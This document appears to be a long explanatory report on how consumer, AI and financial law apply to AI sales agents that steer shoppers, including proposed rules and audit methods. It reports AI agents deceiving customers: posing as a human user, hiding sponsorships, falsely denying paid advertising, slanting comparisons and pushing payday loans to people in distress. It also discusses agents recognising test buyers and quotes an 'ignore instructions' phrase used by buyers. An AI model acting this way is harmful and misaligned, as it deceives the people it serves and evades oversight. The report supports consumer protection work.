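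Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely. The European Commission counts over-indebtedness as such a situation and gives the example of an algorithm that aims predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes. An assistant that steers customers in serious financial trouble to expensive payday loans may therefore be banned. Loneliness isn't on the list, because anyone can experience it, but a companion app that exploits it to sell things may still break Article 5(1)(a).

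The AI Act doesn't exempt advertising from its ban on manipulative AI, though people sometimes claim it does. The claim comes from recital 29, part of the introductory text that explains the Act's purpose. Common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law "should not, in themselves, be regarded as constituting harmful manipulative AI-enabled practices", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Recital 29*. So advertising isn't manipulative merely because it is advertising. The sentence doesn't protect an advertisement that breaks consumer law, and a lawful advertisement could in principle still be part of something that meets all the conditions of the ban. The European Commission gives an example of prohibited AI advertising, a system that secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy.

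The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes do not affect selling. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans to Article 5 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans come into force on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

### Telling buyers that they are talking to an AI

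Article 50 of the AI Act is more relevant to everyday shopping. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that talk with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A shop counts as the provider if it develops a chatbot, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The amendment postponed part of Article 50 for existing systems, but Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* confirms that the delay applies to the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, which a shopper wouldn't see.

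The duty doesn't apply if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. They exclude systems that may be used by people who are less able to tell, such as children or some elderly people, and nearly every online shop may have such users. A note in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the agent an "assistant".

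One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, insurance and companion apps, and a truthful answer whenever someone asks whether they are talking to an AI. It also wants agents to disclose whom they act for. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and Article 50 itself requires only a notice that people are dealing with an AI. Nell acts for the shop, so even on the Commission's reading it probably wouldn't have to name the Corvane's maker.

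Article 50 therefore doesn't settle whether the shop must disclose the fee. In the experiment with advertising in a general chatbot, one participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. If a real company's chatbot gave that answer, it could be a misleading statement under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and the company would have to defend it even if it had labelled the chatbot as Article 50 requires. Fines for breaking Article 50 itself can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

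The US has no general federal duty to tell consumers that they are dealing with an AI. Since 2019, California has forbidden companies to use a bot to sell something online while intending to mislead people about its artificial identity, but a company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law. In the UK, the CMA tells businesses to disclose that customers are dealing with an AI if this might affect their decisions.

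### The three sales lines

The table gives the likely result for each line, inferred from the tests above. The UK result would usually match the EU one.

| Sales line | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| "I have worn these for years", no AI label | Deceptive | Misleading, probably posing as a consumer, and a breach of Article 50 |
| The same line under a clear AI label | Doubtful | Doubtful, though a false statement |
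| Concealed commission in a shop's own chat | Doubtful | Probably unlawful if the fee decides the ranking |
| Concealed commission in an apparently independent comparison | Probably deceptive | Probably unlawful |
| "Might last longer", with evidence | Lawful | Lawful |
| "Might last longer", without evidence | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The first line is easy to prove false, since software has no feet, but a claimant must also show that a reasonable buyer might believe it. Many people will believe it if the chat window shows a woman's name and photograph with no mention of AI. If the agent is clearly labelled as AI, the shop can argue that everybody takes the remark as a figure of speech. But a buyer may still understand it as a loose way of reporting long experience, perhaps from thousands of customers, and she has been misled if the shop has no such experience to report. A regulator could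 ask a sample of shoppers what they thought the agent meant.

The first difficulty with the commission is finding out that it exists. The evidence is in a contract between the shop and the Corvane's maker, and perhaps in the agent's instructions, and the man can see neither. A regulator can demand these documents, but a private claimant usually has to sue first.

The claimant then has to show that the commission mattered, unless the EU's ban on undisclosed paid rankings applies. The shop might cite the e-book experiment, which didn't establish that a warning and labels change what people choose. But the experiment couldn't rule out a legally relevant effect, and the labelled group reported bias more often, which suggests that disclosure changed how some people saw the advice. It helps the shop that everyone knows shops make money from what they sell. But a buyer is less likely to expect a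 special fee for one machine, and on a comparison site he may not expect the adviser to favour any seller.

The shirt is the hardest case for a claimant, and it should be, because a shop may make a true and relevant remark in order to earn more. If the shop has washed both shirts fifty times and the more expensive one held up better, the agent can tell customers so. But "might last longer" is literally true of almost any shirt, so its literal truth does little to show that the remark isn't misleading. The FTC and European courts both consider the overall impression a claim gives, and a buyer may reasonably assume that the shop has some grounds for the remark.

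The outcome of a case can depend on who has to produce the evidence. EU courts and authorities can require a trader to prove a factual claim, and may treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. The FTC can bring a case because a company had no reasonable basis for its claim, but it has to show how buyers would have understood the claim. Both would struggle to challenge the remark that a shirt "feels more premium", because it is too vague to test. US lawyers call such remarks puffery.

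A slanted comparison, like those in the e-book experiment, is much harder to challenge in law than any of these lines, because it may contain nothing provably false. A claimant could argue that the overall presentation was misleading or left out important information. But in a dispute over a book that costs less than $10, she would have to persuade a court that a fairer description might have changed an ordinary reader's decision.

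### Who answers for the agent

A company can't avoid liability by blaming its software. In the best-known ruling, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

The CMA likewise tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. Businesses should train and test agents with consumer law in mind, have someone with suitable experience check their conversations regularly, and correct problems quickly, especially if an agent talks to many people or to vulnerable customers. Without going to court first, the CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide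 turnover and make it compensate consumers. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) describes these powers as applying to AI agents and people alike.

The deployer has the least excuse under these rules, but other companies can be liable too. In the US, an advertiser can be responsible for misleading endorsements it paid for, so the Corvane's maker has reason to care how Nell earns the fee. Article 5 of the AI Act applies both to companies that provide a prohibited system and to those that use it. A developer that only supplies a general language model is less involved in the sale, and a buyer would find it much harder to hold the developer liable for one misleading reply.

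Liability is also less clear when a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, misdescribes a shop's product. Downes points out this gap in an article for the British consumer organisation Which?, *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*. The shop may never have seen the description, and the chatbot company may argue that it isn't selling the product. That argument is much less convincing if the company takes a commission on the sale.

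Regulators have so far focused more on how companies sell AI than on how AI sells other things. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three FTC cases between April 2025 and February 2026 over deceptive marketing claims about AI. In one of them, the FTC (2025) accused Air AI, which sold conversational AI to businesses, of making false promises about earnings and refunds. An earlier case concerned DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" and, according to the FTC, hadn't tested whether it was as good as a human lawyer. In each case the FTC objected to claims people had made about a product, so none of these cases tested how the law applies to a chatbot's own sales talk.

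In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of generating detailed customer reviews with specifics unrelated to what the user had typed. It later reopened its final order on its own initiative and set it aside, a step that Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes as extremely rare. The reversal gives little protection to a shop that has its own agent invent a customer, because the shop is making the false claim itself, while Rytr supplied a tool that other people could misuse.

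It is also hard to get consumers' money back. If a company has broken only the general ban on deception, the FTC may first have to obtain a final order in its own administrative proceedings and then sue in federal court. In May, DLA Piper (2026) described this two-step process in a case about an advertising business. The process is shorter if the company has broken a specific rule, such as the one on fake testimonials. In March, Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection work, named "returning money to consumers misled by bad actors" as a priority (Mufarrige (2026), in *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium*). But the FTC is unlikely to start with cases that take two proceedings and recover a few dollars per buyer.

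American buyers can't sue under the FTC Act, so they have to use state consumer laws, many of which require proof of a loss. EU countries must give consumers harmed by unfair practices a way to get compensation and, where appropriate, a lower price or an end to the contract. Hardly anyone will go to court over a shirt that cost €1 too much, so enforcement for small losses depends on regulators and on organisations that can sue for many buyers at once.

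### Stricter duties for investment advisers

A shop may recommend the product that earns it most, as long as it doesn't mislead or improperly pressure the buyer, but an investment adviser may not. In the EU, a law called MiFID II requires investment firms to act honestly, fairly and professionally in their clients' best interests. Before recommending an investment, an adviser must find out about the client's knowledge, finances, aims and ability to bear losses, and the recommendation must suit those circumstances. The detailed rules also require firms to consider whether an equivalent product would suit the client, taking cost and complexity into account. People who sell insurance must also act in their customers' best interests.

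In the US, Regulation Best Interest has applied to brokers since 2020. A broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer may not put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. The broker must consider the recommendation's risks, rewards and costs, and have a reasonable basis for thinking it is in the customer's best interest. The firm must disclose conflicts of interest and eliminate some of them, such as time-limited contests to sell particular investments.

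Under these investment rules, a customer of the bank whose chatbot promoted the worse index fund could challenge the recommendation as unsuitable, whereas ordinary consumer law would require her to show that the advice was misleading. The bank knew how much she was investing, and a simple calculation showed that the other fund would leave her with more. Telling her that the bank might profit wouldn't make the recommendation suitable.

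The stricter duties don't abolish commissions. EU advisers who don't claim to be independent can receive commissions that improve the service if the client knows about them, and US brokers earn commissions too. The UK went further and banned commissions from product providers on most new retail investment advice at the end of 2012. The duties apply only to regulated financial business. An agent selling a $2,000 mattress can ask about the buyer's bad back, her budget and her worries, much as an adviser would, without taking on a general duty to put her interests first.

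## Proposed protections and the evidence for them

Lawmakers could require AI agents that advise shoppers to put the shoppers' interests first, as investment advisers must do for their clients. Most proposals are less demanding and would require companies to tell buyers more, stop using certain sales techniques or check what their agents do. Researchers have tested only a few of these ideas, and seldom on people spending their own money.

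### What to tell the buyer

The home-goods shop could disclose three separate facts about Nell. The man with the dog would learn from "This is an AI" that Nell has never vacuumed a floor, which would protect him from being misled by the invented dog. He would learn from "This is sponsored" that somebody paid for the Corvane's place in the reply. If he also saw "I am instructed to promote this", he could take that instruction into account when reading everything else Nell writes, including its warnings about the Pellow.

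Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) tested the first statement in *Machines vs. Humans*, an experiment in which a financial company phoned more than 6,200 customers to sell them loans. When a voice chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. But the statement may put people off a good loan as readily as a bad one. The effect is probably much smaller today for someone who opens a shop's chat window expecting software.

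The evidence that disclosing sponsorship protects consumers is weak. In the e-book experiment, people who saw a warning and labels chose sponsored books less often, but the difference could be due to chance.

Nobody seems to have tested the third statement in full. The e-book shoppers learned that the chatbot would promote some books, but not that it might play down the others. The investors learned that their bank could profit, but not from which fund. A 2025 Utah law comes close to requiring the statement for mental health chatbots, which must disclose any agreement to promote a product they advertise.

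Notices may fail because people stop reading them, or because a notice makes the seller look honest. Some models in the e-book experiment turned sponsorship into a selling point. A shop could prevent that by having its own software display the notice just above the order button, outside the model's control: "We earn $20 more if you buy the Corvane. The Pellow also fits what you asked for."

A better test would show each of the three statements to a random half of shoppers, independently of the other two, which makes eight versions. Every shopper would count in all three comparisons, so about 3,000 shoppers would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a 5-point change from any one statement. The researchers should also vary whether the sponsored product is the better or the worse one, because a good disclosure would make buyers refuse the worse product without putting them off the better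 one. This would require more shoppers.

### Selling the place but not the words

A stricter rule would let sponsors buy a position in the reply but no influence over what the agent writes. In the e-book experiment, people chose sponsored books far less often in the placement chat than when the model could also slant the descriptions. Such a rule would therefore have prevented most of the steering while still letting the site sell the top position.

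The rule would cover slanted comparisons and one-sided caveats, which are hard to challenge one sentence at a time, but not the choice of which products to show. For that choice, Zac and Gal suggest more varied rankings, limits on steering by price, and openness about the criteria behind a recommendation.

Capping the sponsor's commission looks less promising. In *Just Ask for a Table*, the rate at which GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight changed by at most 7 percentage points when the commission rose from 1% to 20%, but by about 80 points when the traveller's wealth rose from $500 to $200,000. A model instructed to favour a sponsor can do so even when the commission is small. A cap might still help by giving the company less reason to write such instructions.

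A shop can sell a labelled advertising slot below the assistant's reply and keep its fees and profit margins out of everything the model receives. This responds to two objections companies could raise, that advertising pays for free assistants and that a shop can't separate advice from sales because it does both. Without that information, the model can't favour products because they earn the shop more, but its advice can still be skewed if the catalogue search has already sorted the products by profit.

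### A duty of loyalty

In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026) propose applying agency law to AI agents. Agency law governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as lawyers and estate agents, and limits their freedom to serve anyone whose interests conflict with their client's. Under these rules, an AI assistant booking a summer holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that meets the traveller's criteria, no matter what another airline offers for a recommendation.

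A loyalty duty is attractive because it doesn't require a list of forbidden techniques. It would cover omitting a product, slanting a caveat, and asking a question that can only lead to something more expensive. It wouldn't always require recommending the cheapest product, because a loyal adviser would recommend the Corvane to someone who needs the suction.

The best evidence for a fiduciary duty, which requires advisers to act in their clients' best interests, comes from human brokers. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) found that US sales of high-fee variable annuities, a retirement product, fell by about half after the government proposed to hold brokers to this duty. But annuity fees are easy to measure and brokers can lose their licences, so it isn't clear that the duty would work as well for AI agents giving advice about everyday purchases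 such as furniture.

Owens and Law expect AI companies to answer that their systems are too complex for anyone to guarantee their loyalty. They reply that this would be an argument against releasing the agents, not against regulating them. The reply works against a company that makes no effort, but if loyalty means never making a mistake, it would also rule out human agents, who Owens and Law say are fallible. A workable duty would probably require companies to take reasonable care, including testing, and to keep conflicting instructions out of the agent.

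Deciding which agents should owe the duty is harder. Owens and Law point to Walmart, whose chief executive told investors in April that shoppers who use its assistant, Sparky, spend roughly 35% more than those who don't. That correlation does not show that Sparky causes the extra spending, and few customers expect a shop's assistant to send them to a rival. The case for imposing the duty is much stronger for a personal agent that holds the user's payment card, or for a shop's agent that presents itself as an independent adviser.

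Consent could also make the duty of loyalty meaningless. Owens and Law say that an estate agent can't represent both buyer and seller, but many US states allow it if both agree. If AI companies could get that agreement through their terms of service, hardly anyone would have a loyal agent.

### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. It would keep the existing bans on misleading and aggressive practices and add new ones. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission itself could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments,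 have yet to take positions. The new rules would apply a year after the law enters into force. In *Digitalregeln*, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) report a timetable under which the rules would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

Article 10 would forbid any trader to design or operate an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The similar ban in the Digital Services Act covers only platforms, whereas this one would also cover a shop's own chat window. It is less certain whether a slanted sentence in a chat reply would count as interface design.

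The proposal also lists 62 practices that are always unfair, ten of which are dark patterns, or interface designs that trick or pressure people. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, mentions creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. A selling agent that writes "only two left" when the warehouse is full would clearly be creating an impression of scarcity. Lawmakers could just as clearly forbid an agent to claim a past, a body or satisfied customers it doesn't have.

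Such bans may not reduce steering much, because agents in the experiments steered people while rarely inventing time pressure or making provably false claims. But a ban on false urgency takes nothing from honest sellers and gives regulators a rule they can apply quickly. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) observes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that existing law often already prohibited dark patterns, but they kept spreading while regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments.

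Articles 26 and 27 deal with software that makes contracts for consumers. When first using the software, a buyer would have to choose whether to approve every purchase, only some kinds of purchase (such as those above a certain price) or none. Dolejš cites the law professor Christoph Busch, who says that a duty to inform buyers should keep such agents from becoming "double agents". These articles seem better suited to an agent that shops for its user than to Nell, which sells for the shop, so Nell would probably remain under the general rules.

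The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time. That figure covers everything from subscriptions to games, and nobody has estimated the share caused by selling agents. European consumer organisations support the measures (BEUC, *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*). Retailers' associations want better enforcement and no unnecessary burdens on businesses that already comply (EUbusiness, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects buyers well enough where AI agents are concerned.

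### Children and vulnerable buyers

The proposal would ban traders from using profiles to target advertising at anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a child. It would also ban influencers from urging children to buy things or to pester their parents. An earlier plan included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this is missing from the proposal's article on advertising.

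Critics disagree about the new test for vulnerable adults. Alongside age, disability and credulity, it covers any circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that ordinary tiredness, loneliness or money trouble can change how a person responds to pressure. Both have a point. The test covers more kinds of trouble than the old one, but the trouble must be serious, so Jill, who worries about lay-offs, might still not qualify as vulnerable.

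A company can't protect vulnerable customers separately unless it finds out who they are, and it could then misuse what it learns. The proposal says that traders needn't collect extra data for this purpose. Before the proposal came out, the DSA Observatory (2026) suggested avoiding the problem by treating the exploitation of a person's vulnerability online as a breach of the care that any professional trader owes. The mattress shop would then have to keep its agent from using any customer's fears, including Jill's, whether or not she belongs to a protected group.

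Companion apps come under another article, on addictive design, which covers certain AI interactions. It mainly requires that users be able to turn addictive features off. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models. The proposal also counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Having a companion say "one more thing" at the end of a chat to keep the user talking could therefore be an unfair practice, even if the user buys nothing.

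### Bills in the United States

American proposals are narrower. *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026) mentions bills in Congress that would make companies disclose how they trained their models. That might reveal a sales aim acquired in training, but not an instruction in the system prompt or a commission. The GUARD Act, as introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would keep minors from using AI companions and make chatbots regularly disclose that they aren't human. The Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018, would give online services a duty of loyalty in how they use people's data, but not in what they recommend. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

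Utah's law on mental health chatbots would be a useful model for state bills about shopping. Besides requiring disclosure, it forbids companies from using what a person types to choose or tailor advertisements. The same ban would go too far for shops, since Nell should consider the dog when suggesting products. A shopping version could let the agent use the man's needs to find products but forbid it from using his worries to pressure him to buy.

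### Checking what agents do

Enforcing these rules requires knowing how an agent behaves. Auditors can read its instructions, but they also need to examine its catalogue search and training, since a sales aim can be built into either without appearing in the instructions. Conversation logs show what the agent told real customers. Because the logs also contain details of customers' budgets, illnesses and family troubles, auditors should work from samples with the names removed.

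Test buyers avoid the privacy problem because they are not real customers. A regulator can invent a hundred shoppers with different needs, have software play them, and record what the agent recommends. EU authorities already have the power to make purchases under a cover identity. A dishonest company might recognise the test buyers and give them an honest agent, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test, so auditors should compare the results with logs from real customers.

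The most informative test changes only the sponsor. Suppose Nell recommends the Corvane in 50% of conversations when neither maker pays and in 70% when the Corvane's maker pays. A test with about 95 conversations under each condition would have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. Detecting a change from 50% to 55% would take nearly 1,600 under each condition, which is still practical when software does the shopping. An outsider can't change the sponsor, so a regulator would need the power to make the company run this test.

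A second language model can also check conversations for steering. Zac and Gal report that a neutral model detected manipulative framing in their shopping conversations "with moderate accuracy". If 100 of 10,000 conversations were steered, a detector that caught 75% of steered conversations and wrongly flagged 25% of honest ones would flag 2,550 conversations, of which only 75 were steered.

The detector would be far better at judging whole agents than single conversations, because a sales instruction normally affects every conversation an agent has. It would flag about 75 of every 100 conversations with a steering agent and about 25 of every 100 with an honest one. A regulator could tell the two apart from a modest sample, provided it knew how often the detector flags an honest agent in the same kind of shop.

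The measured rate of concealment depends heavily on which model does the grading. In *Just Ask for a Table*, three language models graded the same 1,000 replies for whether the assistant had hidden a sponsorship. One found concealment in 5% of the replies, and the others in 33% and 34%. In an early version, the grader was also given the assistant's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure. The measured rate was 3%, compared with about 96% in the experiment it was meant to repeat. A company grading its own agent could miss concealment through a similar mistake, so people should check a sample of the grades.

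Greubel and colleagues suggest using low customer satisfaction as an additional warning sign, since investors in their study rated bad advice slightly lower than good advice. They say that it should only supplement real comparisons of products. Satisfaction ratings would not have revealed a problem in the e-book experiment.

### Screening out products that are always worse

Greubel and colleagues also propose that a firm should not recommend a dominated product over one with equivalent benefits, unless it documents a fact about the client that makes the dominated product the better choice. They say the firm should also record the alternatives it considered.

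For the two index funds, the bank's software could easily run this check and block the worse recommendation. Greubel and colleagues cite research showing that human sellers do make such recommendations. Insurance agents on commission recommended policies that were worse than an alternative in some respect and better in none, and brokers sold the more expensive of two otherwise identical securities. Greubel and colleagues haven't tested the check on a working chatbot.

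The screen fails as soon as products differ in quality or in ways that are a matter of taste:

| | Corvane | Pellow |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $189 | $129 |
| Suction | Stronger | Weaker |
| Weight | Heavier | Lighter |

The Corvane may be a sensible choice for a woman with thick carpets and no stairs, but a man with three flights of stairs and a bad back should probably take the Pellow. Because neither machine dominates the other, the screen won't prevent Nell from recommending the Corvane to both of them to earn the fee.

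Dominance quickly becomes rare as the number of features grows. If each of two products is equally likely to be better on any given feature, independently of the others, the chance that one is better on all n features is 2 × (1/2)^n. That is 50% for two features, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Real features aren't independent, but the pattern holds well enough that a maker can escape the screen by adding a small brush to an otherwise worse machine.

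The exception for individual clients is another weak point, because a language model can always find a reason to use it. The assistant that sold a realistic novel to a fantasy reader did so by appealing to the reader's "adventurous spirit". Records would help, since an auditor could check whether such reasons appear only when they favour the sponsor. For most shopping, the better test is to change the sponsor and see whether the recommendation changes, because this doesn't require deciding which product is best.

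### What buyers can do themselves

Buyers can also instruct the agent. *Just Ask for a Table*, from May 2026, tested four additions to a traveller's message, each of at most about thirty tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The table shows how often the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight with each addition.

| Added to the message | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
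|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight at an acceptable time | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request almost removed the effect in all twelve models. The largest remaining effect was in IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro, which still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time. With GPT-4o, the request also worked better than a company instruction to consider only the customer's interest. The company instruction reduced sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the traveller's request reduced them to zero.

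The paper's title overstates the table's effect, though. The most effective request asked for a table but also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without the table. Nobody tested a table alone. Picking the cheapest option makes sense for two similar flights, but less so for products that vary more in quality, such as vacuum cleaners or mattresses.

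No shoppers took part in these tests. A real buyer has to suspect a problem, know what to type, read the table and act on it. The tests also gave the models both flights, but a shop's agent can fill a neutral-looking table with products its search has already favoured. A shop could test the idea by giving a random half of its customers a "compare neutrally" button and comparing what the two groups buy.

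The paper makes an exception for harmful products. The ten open-weight models promoted a payday lender to a customer in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials. The paper argues that such a customer is in no position to compare offers, so the model's safety training is the only protection. This is plausible but untested, because the paper tried the four requests only on flights. A table comparing the yearly cost of a payday loan with that of an ordinary loan might help some people.

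### What companies promise

Developers have their own rules, which differ mainly in what they cover. OpenAI promises that advertisers don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them not to steer people by hiding relevant facts or emphasizing facts selectively. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would carry no advertising. Under its constitution for Claude, companies may give Claude a persona and limit what it discusses, but may not use it to manipulate people against their interests, for instance with false urgency.

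Google sells ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and had extended these ads to eleven more countries by December 2025. Its generative AI policy bans fraud and presenting machine-written text as human-written in order to deceive. Amazon forbids its cloud customers to use its AI services for intentional deception, while its own assistant operates in a shop that sells advertising.

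A promise about ChatGPT doesn't bind a shop that builds Nell on an OpenAI model. Rules about how the model itself behaves apply in such shops too, but they protect customers only if the model follows them. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never pushed payday loans, but it readily sold sponsored e-books when told to. It came out shortly before Anthropic's current constitution, so newer models may behave differently. Developers could show whether they do by publishing how often each new model promotes a worse product when a shop tells it to.

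### After the sale

Refunds can help buyers whichever technique the agent used. In the EU and the UK, people who buy online can generally cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage and some goods are exempt. US federal law has no such general right, so buyers there usually depend on the shop's policy.

But the man who is happy with his Corvane has no reason to return it. Some of the e-book shoppers gave up their book only after they learned they had been steered. Bartholomew also cites research suggesting that AI shopping agents can make people less likely to return products. A refund right would protect buyers better if the shop had to disclose its commission in the order confirmation, while they can still cancel. Nobody has tested this, and the extra returns would cost honest shops money too.

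Subscriptions need a different remedy because the buyer may forget about them. Under the Digital Fairness Act, a free trial would become a paid contract only if the consumer expressly confirmed it at the end of the trial. Busch and colleagues include the criticism that this rule doesn't apply to trials that cost a token amount, so a company could avoid it by charging €1.
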